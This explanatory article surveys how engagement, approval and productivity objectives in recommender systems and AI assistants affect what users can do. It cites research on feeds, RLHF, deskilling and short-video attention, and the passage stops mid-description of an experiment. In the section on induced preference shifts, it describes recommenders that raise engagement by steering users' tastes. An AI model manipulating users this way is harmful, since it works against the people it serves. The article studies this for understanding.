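# Engagement, approval and productivity as objectives in recommender and assistant systems, and their effects on what users can do

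## What these systems are trained to maximise, and what user capability means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the social media posts, videos, songs, products and suggested accounts a person sees on an online service. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly carries out whole tasks, from drafting a letter to writing a program. Billions of people scroll through recommended items every day, and more than a billion use assistants.

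Engineers build recommender and assistant systems by optimisation. They choose a quantity, the objective, and adjust the system to make it as large as they can. For a social feed, the objective is mostly engagement, meaning observed use such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. For an assistant, it is largely people's approval of its answers, and employers who pay for assistants look for more output per hour. Each of these quantities is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. None of them measures whether users become more or less capable over time.

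### How a recommender ranks items

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a primer for policymakers and product designers, describes a recommender pipeline with four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation uses a quick, rough method to cut the remaining items, sometimes billions, to a shortlist. Ranking scores each shortlisted item for the particular user. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for secondary goals, such as avoiding a run of posts from one source.

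The objective enters at the ranking stage. A machine-learned model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on an item, mostly from how people with similar histories responded to similar items. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of action 1 × its probability) + (weight of action 2 × its probability) + …

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this weighted sum as the typical core of a ranking system, though the full version often has hundreds more terms. The paper draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Some platforms train a neural network to produce the score directly. People still decide what counts, because the network learns from the values they assign to past behaviour.

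Real weights are available for one platform, the social network X, which published the code and weights behind its main feed in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch story in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today, citing Business Insider's analysis of the code, lists weights of 0.5 points for a like, about 5 for a reply, about 20 for a share by copied link and −234 for a report to moderators. The table applies those four weights to two imaginary posts. Post A explains how compound interest works, and Post B mocks people who rent their homes. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and the sum leaves out X's other terms.

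| Predicted action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Share by copied link | 20 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.177** | | **0.303** |

The jibe, B, ranks first even though this user is less than half as likely to like it as A and five times as likely to report it. Its lead comes entirely from expected replies, the only row in which it scores higher. Reducing the weight on replies from 5 to 1 reverses the order, with A scoring 0.137 and B 0.063. The weights therefore affect what people see, and platforms do change them. Cunningham and colleagues note that in 2021 Facebook removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares from its ranking of political posts. Published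 weights also become outdated quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* recorded that Twitter, now X, changed its formula soon after first releasing it in 2023.

No line in the table measures whether the reader now understands compound interest. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a practical reason for relying on engagement in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A company may care about revenue, about users coming back, and perhaps about civic goals, but it has no good way to trace any of these to a single decision about what to show next, whereas engagement provides feedback on every item. Ziv Epstein, who led a recent study of X's feed, says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms use engagement because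 it is easy to measure.

Platforms tune their recommender systems with A/B tests. Engineers show a changed ranking to a random group of users and compare the results with those from users who still see the old one. Zou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, treat this as a necessary step in industrial work and include only papers whose methods had been through a live A/B test. According to their survey, content platforms mainly want people to spend more time on the service, while shops want a higher total value of sales.

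It helps to know which decision a given number feeds. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels:

- the predictions inside the ranking formula, such as the probability of a click;
- the results that decide whether a change launches, typically from a test of one or two weeks;
- the results that teams answer for over six to twelve months, which come from comparison with a group of users who never received the changes;
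- the company's headline figures, such as revenue or daily active users.

A platform that "maximises engagement" might be doing so at any of these levels, and a change that raises engagement at one level can lower it at another. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose above the comparison group's within three months. Facebook saw the reverse when it removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. They were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A two-week test could have misled either company about its commercial interest. Skills often take months or years to build or lose, so a short test would be a poor way to detect changes in them, even if it included a measure of skill.

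Engagement ranking holds users' attention, as its designers intended. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and over the next three months those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

### How an assistant is trained

Developers start with a language model trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further to imitate examples of good answers.

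The next stage is preference alignment. The model produces several responses to the same request, and people judge which are better, though other AI models working from written criteria now make many of these judgements. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kinds of responses people tend to choose. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards responses that score well. For code and mathematics, developers also use rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether the software passes its tests.

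Suppose a student asks for help with an equation. One response solves it, and another gives the first step and asks the student to try the next. Someone judging which response better answers the request will probably pick the full solution, while a teacher thinking about next week's exam might pick the hint. If most comparisons come from people judging in the first way, the reward model will score full solutions higher, and the assistant will learn to supply them. This result depends on whom the developers ask and what they ask them to judge, and the method itself does not force it.

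In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) look for signs that developers consider the effect on users' abilities. They describe the prevailing aims of alignment as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, then search the technical documents of seven model families from 2022 to 2025 for a list of risks. Toxicity, misuse and factual errors appear throughout, but deskilling, the loss of a skill or the failure to form one because a system does the work, hardly appears. Among roughly 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, they count ten on cognitive and mental health and none on deskilling. A keyword search of titles and abstracts will miss work that uses other terms, so the count of zero is probably slightly too low, but the imbalance is too large for missed papers to explain.

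Once an assistant is on sale, companies also measure retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Organisations that buy it for their staff ask how many tasks the staff complete and how much time they save. Even when these measures are not training objectives, they influence which version a company releases and what it tries to improve next. If an analyst finishes a report in 40 minutes instead of 90, the measured saving is 50 minutes whether she now understands the subject better or has stopped thinking about it.

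Larger datasets have the same limitation. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, discusses the Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on more than four million conversations with an assistant. The index classes about 57% of use as augmentation, where the person and assistant work together, and 43% as automation, where the assistant takes over the task. These labels describe the interaction but don't show whether the person could do the task alone afterwards.

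### What user capability means

User capability is a person's lasting ability to do, judge and learn things. It includes the ability to use tools well and check what they produce.

Companies and researchers already measure several things that are similar to user capability. One is satisfaction, which can easily differ from capability because people enjoy lessons that teach them little. Well-being is broader and concerns how a person's life is going, so someone who hands over a tedious skill may become happier but less capable. Closer to capability is what Moehring and colleagues call long-term user value, meaning outcomes that fit a person's considered, forward-looking preferences and help them achieve their aspirations. But it still depends on what the person aspires to. A driver who has thought it over and does not care about finding the way without satellite navigation can lose that ability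 with no loss of long-term value by this definition.

Capability also differs from basic cognitive capacities such as working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and manipulate at once. An accountant may forget how to do long division while their working memory stays unchanged. Loss of a skill is therefore not evidence that a technology has damaged people's brains, and people who score normally on a memory test may still have lost skills.

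The confusion that matters most is with assisted performance: how well a person does a task while the system is available. Fan sets this out in symbols. Let *Y* be the immediate output, such as the essay or the working code. Let *K*₀ be what the person can do without the tool at the start, and *K*₁ what the person can do without it after a period of use. The change in unassisted ability is

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

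where the test of *K*₁ should come after a delay and include unfamiliar problems. A company can watch *Y* all day. To learn Δ*K*, somebody has to take the tool away and test people, twice.

### Performance, learning and offloading

Psychologists drew this distinction long before AI assistants existed. Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork, whose 2015 review Fan builds on, separate performance, which can be observed during practice, from learning, which lasts after a delay and a change of conditions. Either can occur without the other. In a classic 1930 experiment, rats learned a maze without performing well in it. They wandered it for days without food and showed little sign of knowing the route, but very soon after the experimenters put food at the end, they ran it about as well as rats that had found food there all along. Students who cram perform well at the end of the session but forget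 much of the material within weeks. They remember more when they spread the same hours over several days.

Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice feel slow and error-prone but produce more durable learning, such as recalling an answer before looking it up. On this account, the effort is part of how the skill forms, so an assistant that removes the effort may also remove the learning. But a difficulty that a novice cannot get past teaches nothing. Fan cites a semester-long trial with 329 students in which those who received only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than those who received direct feedback.

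In a 2016 review, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert define cognitive offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental work that a task demands. Examples include writing a shopping list and tilting the head to read a crooked sign. People offload constantly and mostly with good reason, since it frees attention for something else. Offloading leads to deskilling when the offloaded work would have built or maintained the skill.

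Fan distinguishes the form of help a system offers, such as full answers or hints, from the mental work the person does: planning, producing, monitoring, checking and correcting. A tool's design does not determine which of this work a person does, because one student can click through hints without thinking while another can examine a full answer line by line.

### Three test cases

An adult who knows arithmetic and uses a calculator to multiply 312 by 48 offloads the multiplication but can still judge the answer. Since 300 times 50 is 15,000, 14,976 looks right and 149,760 would be an obvious mistake. Years of using a calculator may make the adult slower at multiplying on paper, which is a small loss of unassisted ability. Their wider capability, which includes using the calculator well, may still have grown.

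A child who has not learned to multiply gets the same answer from the same calculator, 14,976, so *Y* is identical. But the child has no estimate to compare it with, would copy down 149,760 just as readily, and has skipped practice that might have developed a sense of size. If the child does all multiplication this way, the result is deskilling in the sense that the skill never forms. The calculator need not have this effect. A child who works out an answer first and then checks it on the calculator still does the useful part of the work.

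The two cases differ in how developed the person's skill is, regardless of age. Fan points out that a person can be an expert in one domain and a beginner in another, as when a professional programmer starts using an unfamiliar code library.

A programmer who can direct an assistant but cannot debug without it is harder to assess. Such a programmer can specify what to build, divide the job into parts and choose the better of two designs. An exam without tools would miss these skills and understate the programmer's capability. A test with the assistant available would overstate it, because using a tool well includes checking its output, and this programmer can check only by asking the assistant that may have made the mistake. In Fan's terms, the programmer still does the planning but no longer does the correction. A more informative test would present code with a fault that the assistant overlooks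 and record what the programmer does.

Under this definition, unassisted ability is one measure of capability among others, and a person can gain in one part of capability while losing in another. The definition does not reduce such a case to a single verdict, and it probably should not. Whether the loss matters depends on how often the tool fails and what the person wants to be able to do.

Capability and the objective can also rise together. A viewer may watch a repair video to the end because it teaches the repair, and a learner may approve of an answer because it made an idea clear. A before-and-after comparison can miss a loss, since a child who learns slowly with an assistant still learns something. The comparison has to be with what the same person would have become able to do under a different design or with no system. Under what conditions does a change that raises engagement, approval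 or output leave people less capable than they would otherwise have been?

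## Engagement and what users want on reflection

Whether extra engagement helps or harms people depends first on what it reveals about them. Companies that rank by engagement can defend the practice with a short argument:

1. People choose what they like.
2. What they do therefore shows what they want.
3. So if people use a service more, they are getting more value from it.

Economists call the second step the revealed-preference assumption. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents the argument through Randy, an information architect at an imaginary technology company. Randy argues that if people spend every spare second watching cat videos, the algorithm should supply more of them. When people tire of cats, they will stop watching and the algorithm will adjust. Randy thinks any other rule would let a few Silicon Valley staff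 decide what is good for everybody else.

Researchers often build the same assumption into their definitions. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025), a mathematical study of users who abandon a platform, equates a user's welfare with the number of likes the user gives.

### The host and the bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly finished. The host sees only the nearly empty bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else, but would still eat a refill. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

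The paper models this as someone scrolling through a feed. In the model, the company wants only to make its users happy, but it cannot observe happiness, so it uses how long they stay as a proxy.

The user in the model has two sides. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the authors treat its preferences as what the person actually wants. Four numbers describe a visit:

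- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing, which the user gives up for every item.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 is still interested. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it.
- *p*, which the authors call moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1.

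When an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether the user stays or leaves.

A visit therefore has two stages. For the first 1/(1 − *q*) items, on average, users get what they came for, and each item brings a net gain of *v̄* − *W*. After that they would like to stop but cannot until an item fails to hook system 1. This overrun lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them costs *W*. Adding the two stages gives:

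items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value per visit = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It anticipates the overrun, and the user stays away if the expected net value is negative.

Suppose *W* = 1, *v̄* = 3 and *q* = 0.8. Interest lasts five items on average and each item brings a net gain of 2, so a visit with no overrun is worth 10. The table shows what happens if the company picks increasingly moreish items and changes nothing else.

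| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

At *p* = 0.9 the visit is nearly three times as long as at the start but worth only a tenth as much. An engineer who saw only the middle column would record steady improvement until the user abruptly quit. The pattern does not depend on these numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the highest engagement gives the user a net value of exactly zero.

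Now suppose the company finds material that holds the user's considered interest for longer, which raises *q* to about 0.93 while *p* stays at zero. The visit again lasts 14 items but is now worth 28. If the company measured only visit length, it could not tell this change from the one that reduced the value to 1.

Moreishness and value can also rise together, since things that grab people are often enjoyable too. If *v̄* rises steadily from 3 towards 4 as *p* goes from 0 towards 1, net value grows with engagement until it peaks at about 11.5, when visits last around six items. It then falls, reaching zero at around 20 items. More engagement therefore means more value only up to the peak, and visit length alone doesn't show where the peak is.

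The paper proves that when the most engaging content is not the best content for the user, the engaging content must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. The second case can leave even a user with perfect self-control worse off. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Suppose a repair course is worth 5 per item and people finish it in two items, while a padded version is worth 1.5 per item and takes ten. With *W* = 1 and *p* = 0, the short course has a net value of 8 and the padded one has a net value of 5, but the padded one gets five times the engagement.

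Maximising engagement does come close to maximising value when no content is very moreish and every item is worth about the same. So the third step of Randy's argument holds for some collections of content and fails for others.

The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones, so it cannot be used to answer Randy's question of what entitles anyone to pick between a person's conflicting desires. It also treats the user's tastes as fixed, though feeds may change them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the model to users who look far enough ahead to steer the algorithm.

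The model also assumes that users estimate the value of a visit correctly. A user who believes that *p* is 0.8 when it is really 0.92 expects a visit worth 6 but gets one worth −1.5, spread over 16 or 17 items. Quitting is the only protection users have in the model, and it fails for those who misjudge the overrun.

### Asking people about the posts they were shown

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each of the 806 American users they recruited, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by the engagement ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order. The researchers did not assign people to different feeds, so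 the audit compares two selections for the same person at one moment.

For every tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the engagement selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary), and 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets. Twitter's internal tests had already found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so the extra time came with a very small gain in what people said they wanted overall and a loss for political tweets.

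The tweets selected for engagement also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Readers reported feeling angrier but also slightly happier, so the feed was not simply unpleasant.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests why a system trained on behaviour might drift this way. Fast emotional reactions are frequent and similar across people, which makes them easier to predict than considered judgements. An insulted reader may reply within seconds, while one who has understood something may sit and think, leaving no useful trace in the data. Lerman's argument is theoretical, though the Twitter results fit it.

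People's ratings are not necessarily the right target. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by those ratings, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because the new selection dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. The selected tweets showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. There were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents. Still, a quick yes or no to a tweet involves little reflection, and the tweets people endorse in a survey may not be the ones that would inform them.

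Young American adults described a similar gap in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), which combined surveys with exercises in arranging a news feed. Their reflections suggested that engagement measures persist because they suit platforms' incentives rather than because they match users' values. Participants can report their own values well, but they are a less reliable source on why companies rank content as they do.

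### Time that people would rather not spend

Some people will pay for a lock on their own phone, which suggests that their use doesn't match what they want on reflection. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which people wanted such a lock. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists then tested two interventions with random assignment.

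For three weeks, people in the first group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that the more people use something now, the more they use it later.

The second let people set daily time limits on their own apps, starting the following day. They got no reward for doing so, yet 89% set limits, and use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. The researchers had guided them through choosing limits, and think the effect would have been smaller otherwise.

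Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the two results and estimated that participants would use social media 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. This figure depends on the model as well as the data, because nobody observed participants without those problems. The estimates also varied widely between people. Self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked directly, about 42% said they did not want to change how much they used their phones.

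These results are strong evidence against the second step of Randy's argument, at least for a large share of users. They are also relevant to the protection that quitting offers in Kleinberg's model, because participants consistently underestimated their future use of the apps.

People can use a platform too much and still be glad it exists. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across American users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users, beyond anything they pay for it, range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

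People who were paid to cut back reported a modest gain in well-being of 0.09 standard deviations, mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. Better concentration might help someone learn, but these results were self-reported, and the experiment did not test what participants could do.

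The participants were adult volunteers, and the study took place during the first year of the pandemic, before short videos took over many feeds. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimated effect of self-control problems.

The study measured whole apps, so it does not show how much of the 48 minutes is due to ranking. Two more recent papers report experiments on ranking itself. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being. This result is consistent with the extra use being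 either worthless or mildly pleasant, since a question about life satisfaction may not detect the value of a few more posts.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 American election. Five alternative rankings promoted material such as news from credible sources or posts likely to appeal across party lines. Taken together, they reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X.

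So a platform's existing ranking does not necessarily maximize the time people spend on it. Longer use also did not clearly go with a better experience, since users' reports of their experiences became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Those reports were pooled over all three platforms and all the rankings, so they are not evidence that the people who spent longer on X enjoyed it less. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

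### What behaviour shows that surveys miss

Satisfaction surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than engagement does. Engagement data are also more trustworthy in one limited sense, because users have to spend time to produce them, while ticking a box to say they want more documentaries takes almost no effort.

Lyngs and colleagues point out that people's survey answers also change depending on when they are asked and whether the same options are presented as gains or as losses. It is hard to say whether to use the latest answer or an average over the past week or year. Regret doesn't settle the matter either, since, as one of Randy's colleagues observes, a person who regrets one way of spending their time might have regretted the alternative even more.

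Ranking by past choices can also leave people better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which consumers benefited substantially more from personalised rankings than from a single bestseller list shown to everyone, although some gained much more than others. Buying something usually takes money and a deliberate step, so purchases probably reflect considered preferences better than swipes do.

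Companies can use behavioural data to detect when engagement is a poor guide to what users want. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting a break into a feed. People who are still interested will carry on after it, but those who have kept going longer than they want to will tend to leave, so if many people leave at the break, the content is probably moreish. A company could also switch on autoplay and see which videos gain the most viewing. If celebrity gossip gains far more than science, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two.

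A small survey can help with the same diagnosis. In the model, once visits pass a certain length, even longer visits are better for the user if *q* is greater than *p* and worse if *p* is greater than *q*. A company could ask a sample of people how satisfied they were and compare their answers with how long they stayed. It could keep using engagement data where that data agrees with the survey.

### From clicks to return visits

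Recommender engineers have long known that clicks are a crude target, since a misleading headline gets a click as easily as a good article. Many have moved towards longer-term objectives, which they often call retention or long-term value. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019), for example, looks at how far people browse and how soon they come back.

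Return visits are better evidence of what users want on reflection than visit length. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models how often people use a service. In its model, users return more often when the recommendations are useful enough, and eventually leave if the recommendations regularly fall short. In Kleinberg's model, users also rely on system 2 to decide whether to return, even if system 1 prolongs the visit.

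In the earlier example, suppose half the users have something better to do, with *W* = 1.5 instead of 1. They quit once *p* passes 0.83, while the others stay until it passes 0.909. As the company raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, the average visit grows from 6 items to 14, and the total number of items viewed rises from 12 to 14 for every two original users. But half the users have left, which the company would notice if it counted users.

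Platforms have some evidence that retention tracks what people say they value. Several told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models that predict survey answers about individual items correlated with long-term retention. Other models did not, and the result depended on how the question was worded and how retention was defined. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on whether the two are correlated.

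"Long-term" can also mean less than it seems to. Xia, Peng and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, define their objective as a sum of immediate signals such as clicks or ratings, with later ones counting for less:

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *r* is the signal at each step and *γ* is a discount factor. The system was tested on simulated users. The sum covers more time than a single click, but it includes only clicks or ratings, so a long run of idle clicks would score well.

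Even real return visits have several possible causes. One is habit, as the lasting effect of the payments showed, although Allcott and colleagues note that a habit may be harmless and can reflect learning. People may also use a platform they wish did not exist because everyone they know is on it and they would miss out if only they left.

Even if people return only because they value the visit, they may gain no ability from it. For example, one user of a language app might study hard, be able to hold a conversation after 18 months, and cancel. Another might spend ten pleasant minutes matching words to pictures every evening for six years and still be unable to order a meal. Measured by retention, the second user is the greater success. This user's habit isn't a failure of self-control, and they might say on reflection that they like the app as it is. A return visit shows at most that someone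 expected it to be better than the alternatives, which they may have done only because the app is entertaining.

Those alternatives depend partly on what the person is able to do. Someone who has let their guitar playing lapse has less to enjoy away from the phone. Kleinberg and colleagues treat *W* as fixed, but by their equations, halving it to 0.5 in the original example would keep the user until *p* passed about 0.96, instead of 0.909. The user would look more loyal to the company, although its content had not improved and the user had only become less able to enjoy anything else.

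## How recommender systems change attention, knowledge and taste

A person who starts watching chess videos out of boredom may love chess a year later. Kleinberg's model assumes fixed tastes, so it can't represent this change. On a real platform, what people see can change what they like, what they know and perhaps how well they concentrate. A recommender can raise engagement by finding content that suits a person or by changing what suits them, and the rise looks the same in both cases.

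### How changing people's tastes can raise engagement

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies the changes a recommender causes in users' tastes, or "induced preference shifts". Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes click more. A recommender can therefore raise engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

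In a made-up example, someone likes cooking lessons and clicks on five per session. If the feed shows celebrity feuds instead, they click on only three items per session for the first four sessions, but then they acquire the taste and click on eight. A system that maximises clicks in the next session will show cooking. Over ten sessions, though, cooking brings 50 clicks and feuds bring 60, so a system that maximises clicks over that period will show feuds. Long-term objectives therefore create an incentive to change users' tastes, even if nobody intends it.

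In the paper's model, a list of numbers *u* describes a user's tastes, and a matching list *x* describes each item. The product *x*·*u* is the item's value to the user, which the model treats as engagement. Users tend to pick what they value, but with some randomness:

probability of choosing *x* ∝ (share of the feed made up of *x*) × exp(*β* × *x*·*u*)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". People pick their favourites consistently when *β* is high and choose almost at random when it is low.

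Carroll and colleagues model changes in taste with a rule adapted from economics, in which people drift towards tastes they expect to be able to satisfy, while giving some weight to what they already like. For example, someone who moves to a town with three football clubs and no opera may come to enjoy football. A feed has a similar influence because users base their expectations on what it has shown them.

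A company cannot observe users' tastes directly, only the items it offered and the ones people chose. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on such records to predict each user's next choice. The network first estimates the user's current tastes, and the formula above turns that estimate into a prediction. To forecast the effects of a new recommender before anyone uses it, they run a simulation in which the recommender offers some items and the program draws a choice using the estimated tastes, adds it to the user's history, and repeats the process. Forecasts should be better when the past data come from many versions of the recommender. Companies that constantly run A/B tests probably have such data.

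A forecast doesn't show whether a shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad shifts and choose two comparisons that they consider fairly safe. One is the user's initial tastes, with no change at all. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning how tastes would have moved if the feed had shown items at random. For either comparison, they calculate:

distance = sum over time of (*x*·*u* with the tastes the recommender produced − *x*·*u* with the safe tastes)

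A large distance means that people value what they are choosing mainly because the feed has changed them.

The researchers tested this on simulated users. They made users with certain tastes more predictable in their choices, so that a recommender would do better by moving users towards those tastes. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, measured first by their tastes at the time and then by the two safe comparisons.

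| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By initial tastes | By tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the chosen items had roughly no value when judged by users' original tastes. The recommender that considered only the next step pushed users in the same direction, but less far, so shortening a system's horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

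The penalty kept users much closer to both safe comparisons. Carroll and colleagues describe the lost engagement as slight, but the penalised planner achieved about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one, and a company might not consider that slight. It achieved only about 8% less than the short-sighted version.

These figures use the simulated users' true tastes, which no company would have. When the researchers estimated tastes from behaviour, the recommenders ranked in the same order, but the unpenalised planner looked better than it was. Its items scored 1.28 by estimated initial tastes, but −0.08 by true ones. An auditor who relied on such estimates could therefore approve a recommender that they should question.

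The simulation shows that the incentive can exist, but not how strong it is on real platforms. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), switching people to a chronological feed in a seven-week field experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues had no significant effect on their partisanship or their feelings towards the other side. The algorithm may have changed those attitudes very little, or it may have changed them earlier and the changes lasted through seven weeks without it.

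Penalising shifts away from the safe comparisons can also discourage recommendations that help people learn. Someone who used to find mathematics dull and now loves it has moved far from both comparisons, so the penalty would count against the recommender that led them there. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless shifts, and they don't want systems that keep tastes fixed. Abilities can change without any change in taste, so changes in ability need separate evidence.

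### Short videos and attention

Most of the research on feeds and mental abilities is about short videos, such as those on TikTok and Instagram Reels. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who used short videos more tended to do worse on attention (*r* = −0.38) and on inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (*r* = −0.41). The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 14% for short-video use and attention.

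Brown (2025) points out in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*, a critical article in *Reason*, that the cognitive results come from only 14 of the studies, all conducted in China. The results also depend heavily on how researchers measured use. Cognition had a correlation of −0.55 with emotional attachment to the apps, −0.37 with addiction scores and only −0.20 with time spent watching. Time spent, the measure closest to what platforms maximise, shares just 4% of its variation with cognition.

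Brown argues that if short videos damaged people's minds, time spent watching should matter more than it does in these results. The weak result for time is a good reason to doubt the more alarming claims, but errors in people's reports of their own viewing could make a real relationship look weaker than it is. The stronger result for addiction is hard to interpret because addiction questionnaires ask about uncontrolled use, so people with poor impulse control will tend to score high whatever effect the videos have.

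Watching short videos may weaken attention, but people who struggle to concentrate may also be drawn to short videos. Nguyen and colleagues classed 87% of the studies they reviewed as correlational. They also cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who found poorer sustained attention among heavier users at a single point in time but no significant change in a longer experiment.

A newer review, *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026), covers 42 more studies, all of people aged 25 or under. It links heavy use, typically four hours a day or more, with inattention and impulsivity, but does not settle the question. None of the studies used phone logs to measure viewing, and 88% were cross-sectional, meaning that they measured each participant only once. On a standard scale for the certainty of medical evidence, the reviewers graded 12 studies low and 30 very low.

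Experiments can provide stronger evidence of cause. In *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory*, Zhai, Guo and Wang (2026) tested students' prospective memory, which is the ability to remember to carry out a planned action, such as taking a pill with dinner. One group spent 40 minutes on their usual short-video feed. The other chose longer videos and had to watch each for at least ten minutes. Everyone then judged the colours of words on a screen while trying to remember to press the space bar whenever a particular cue appeared.

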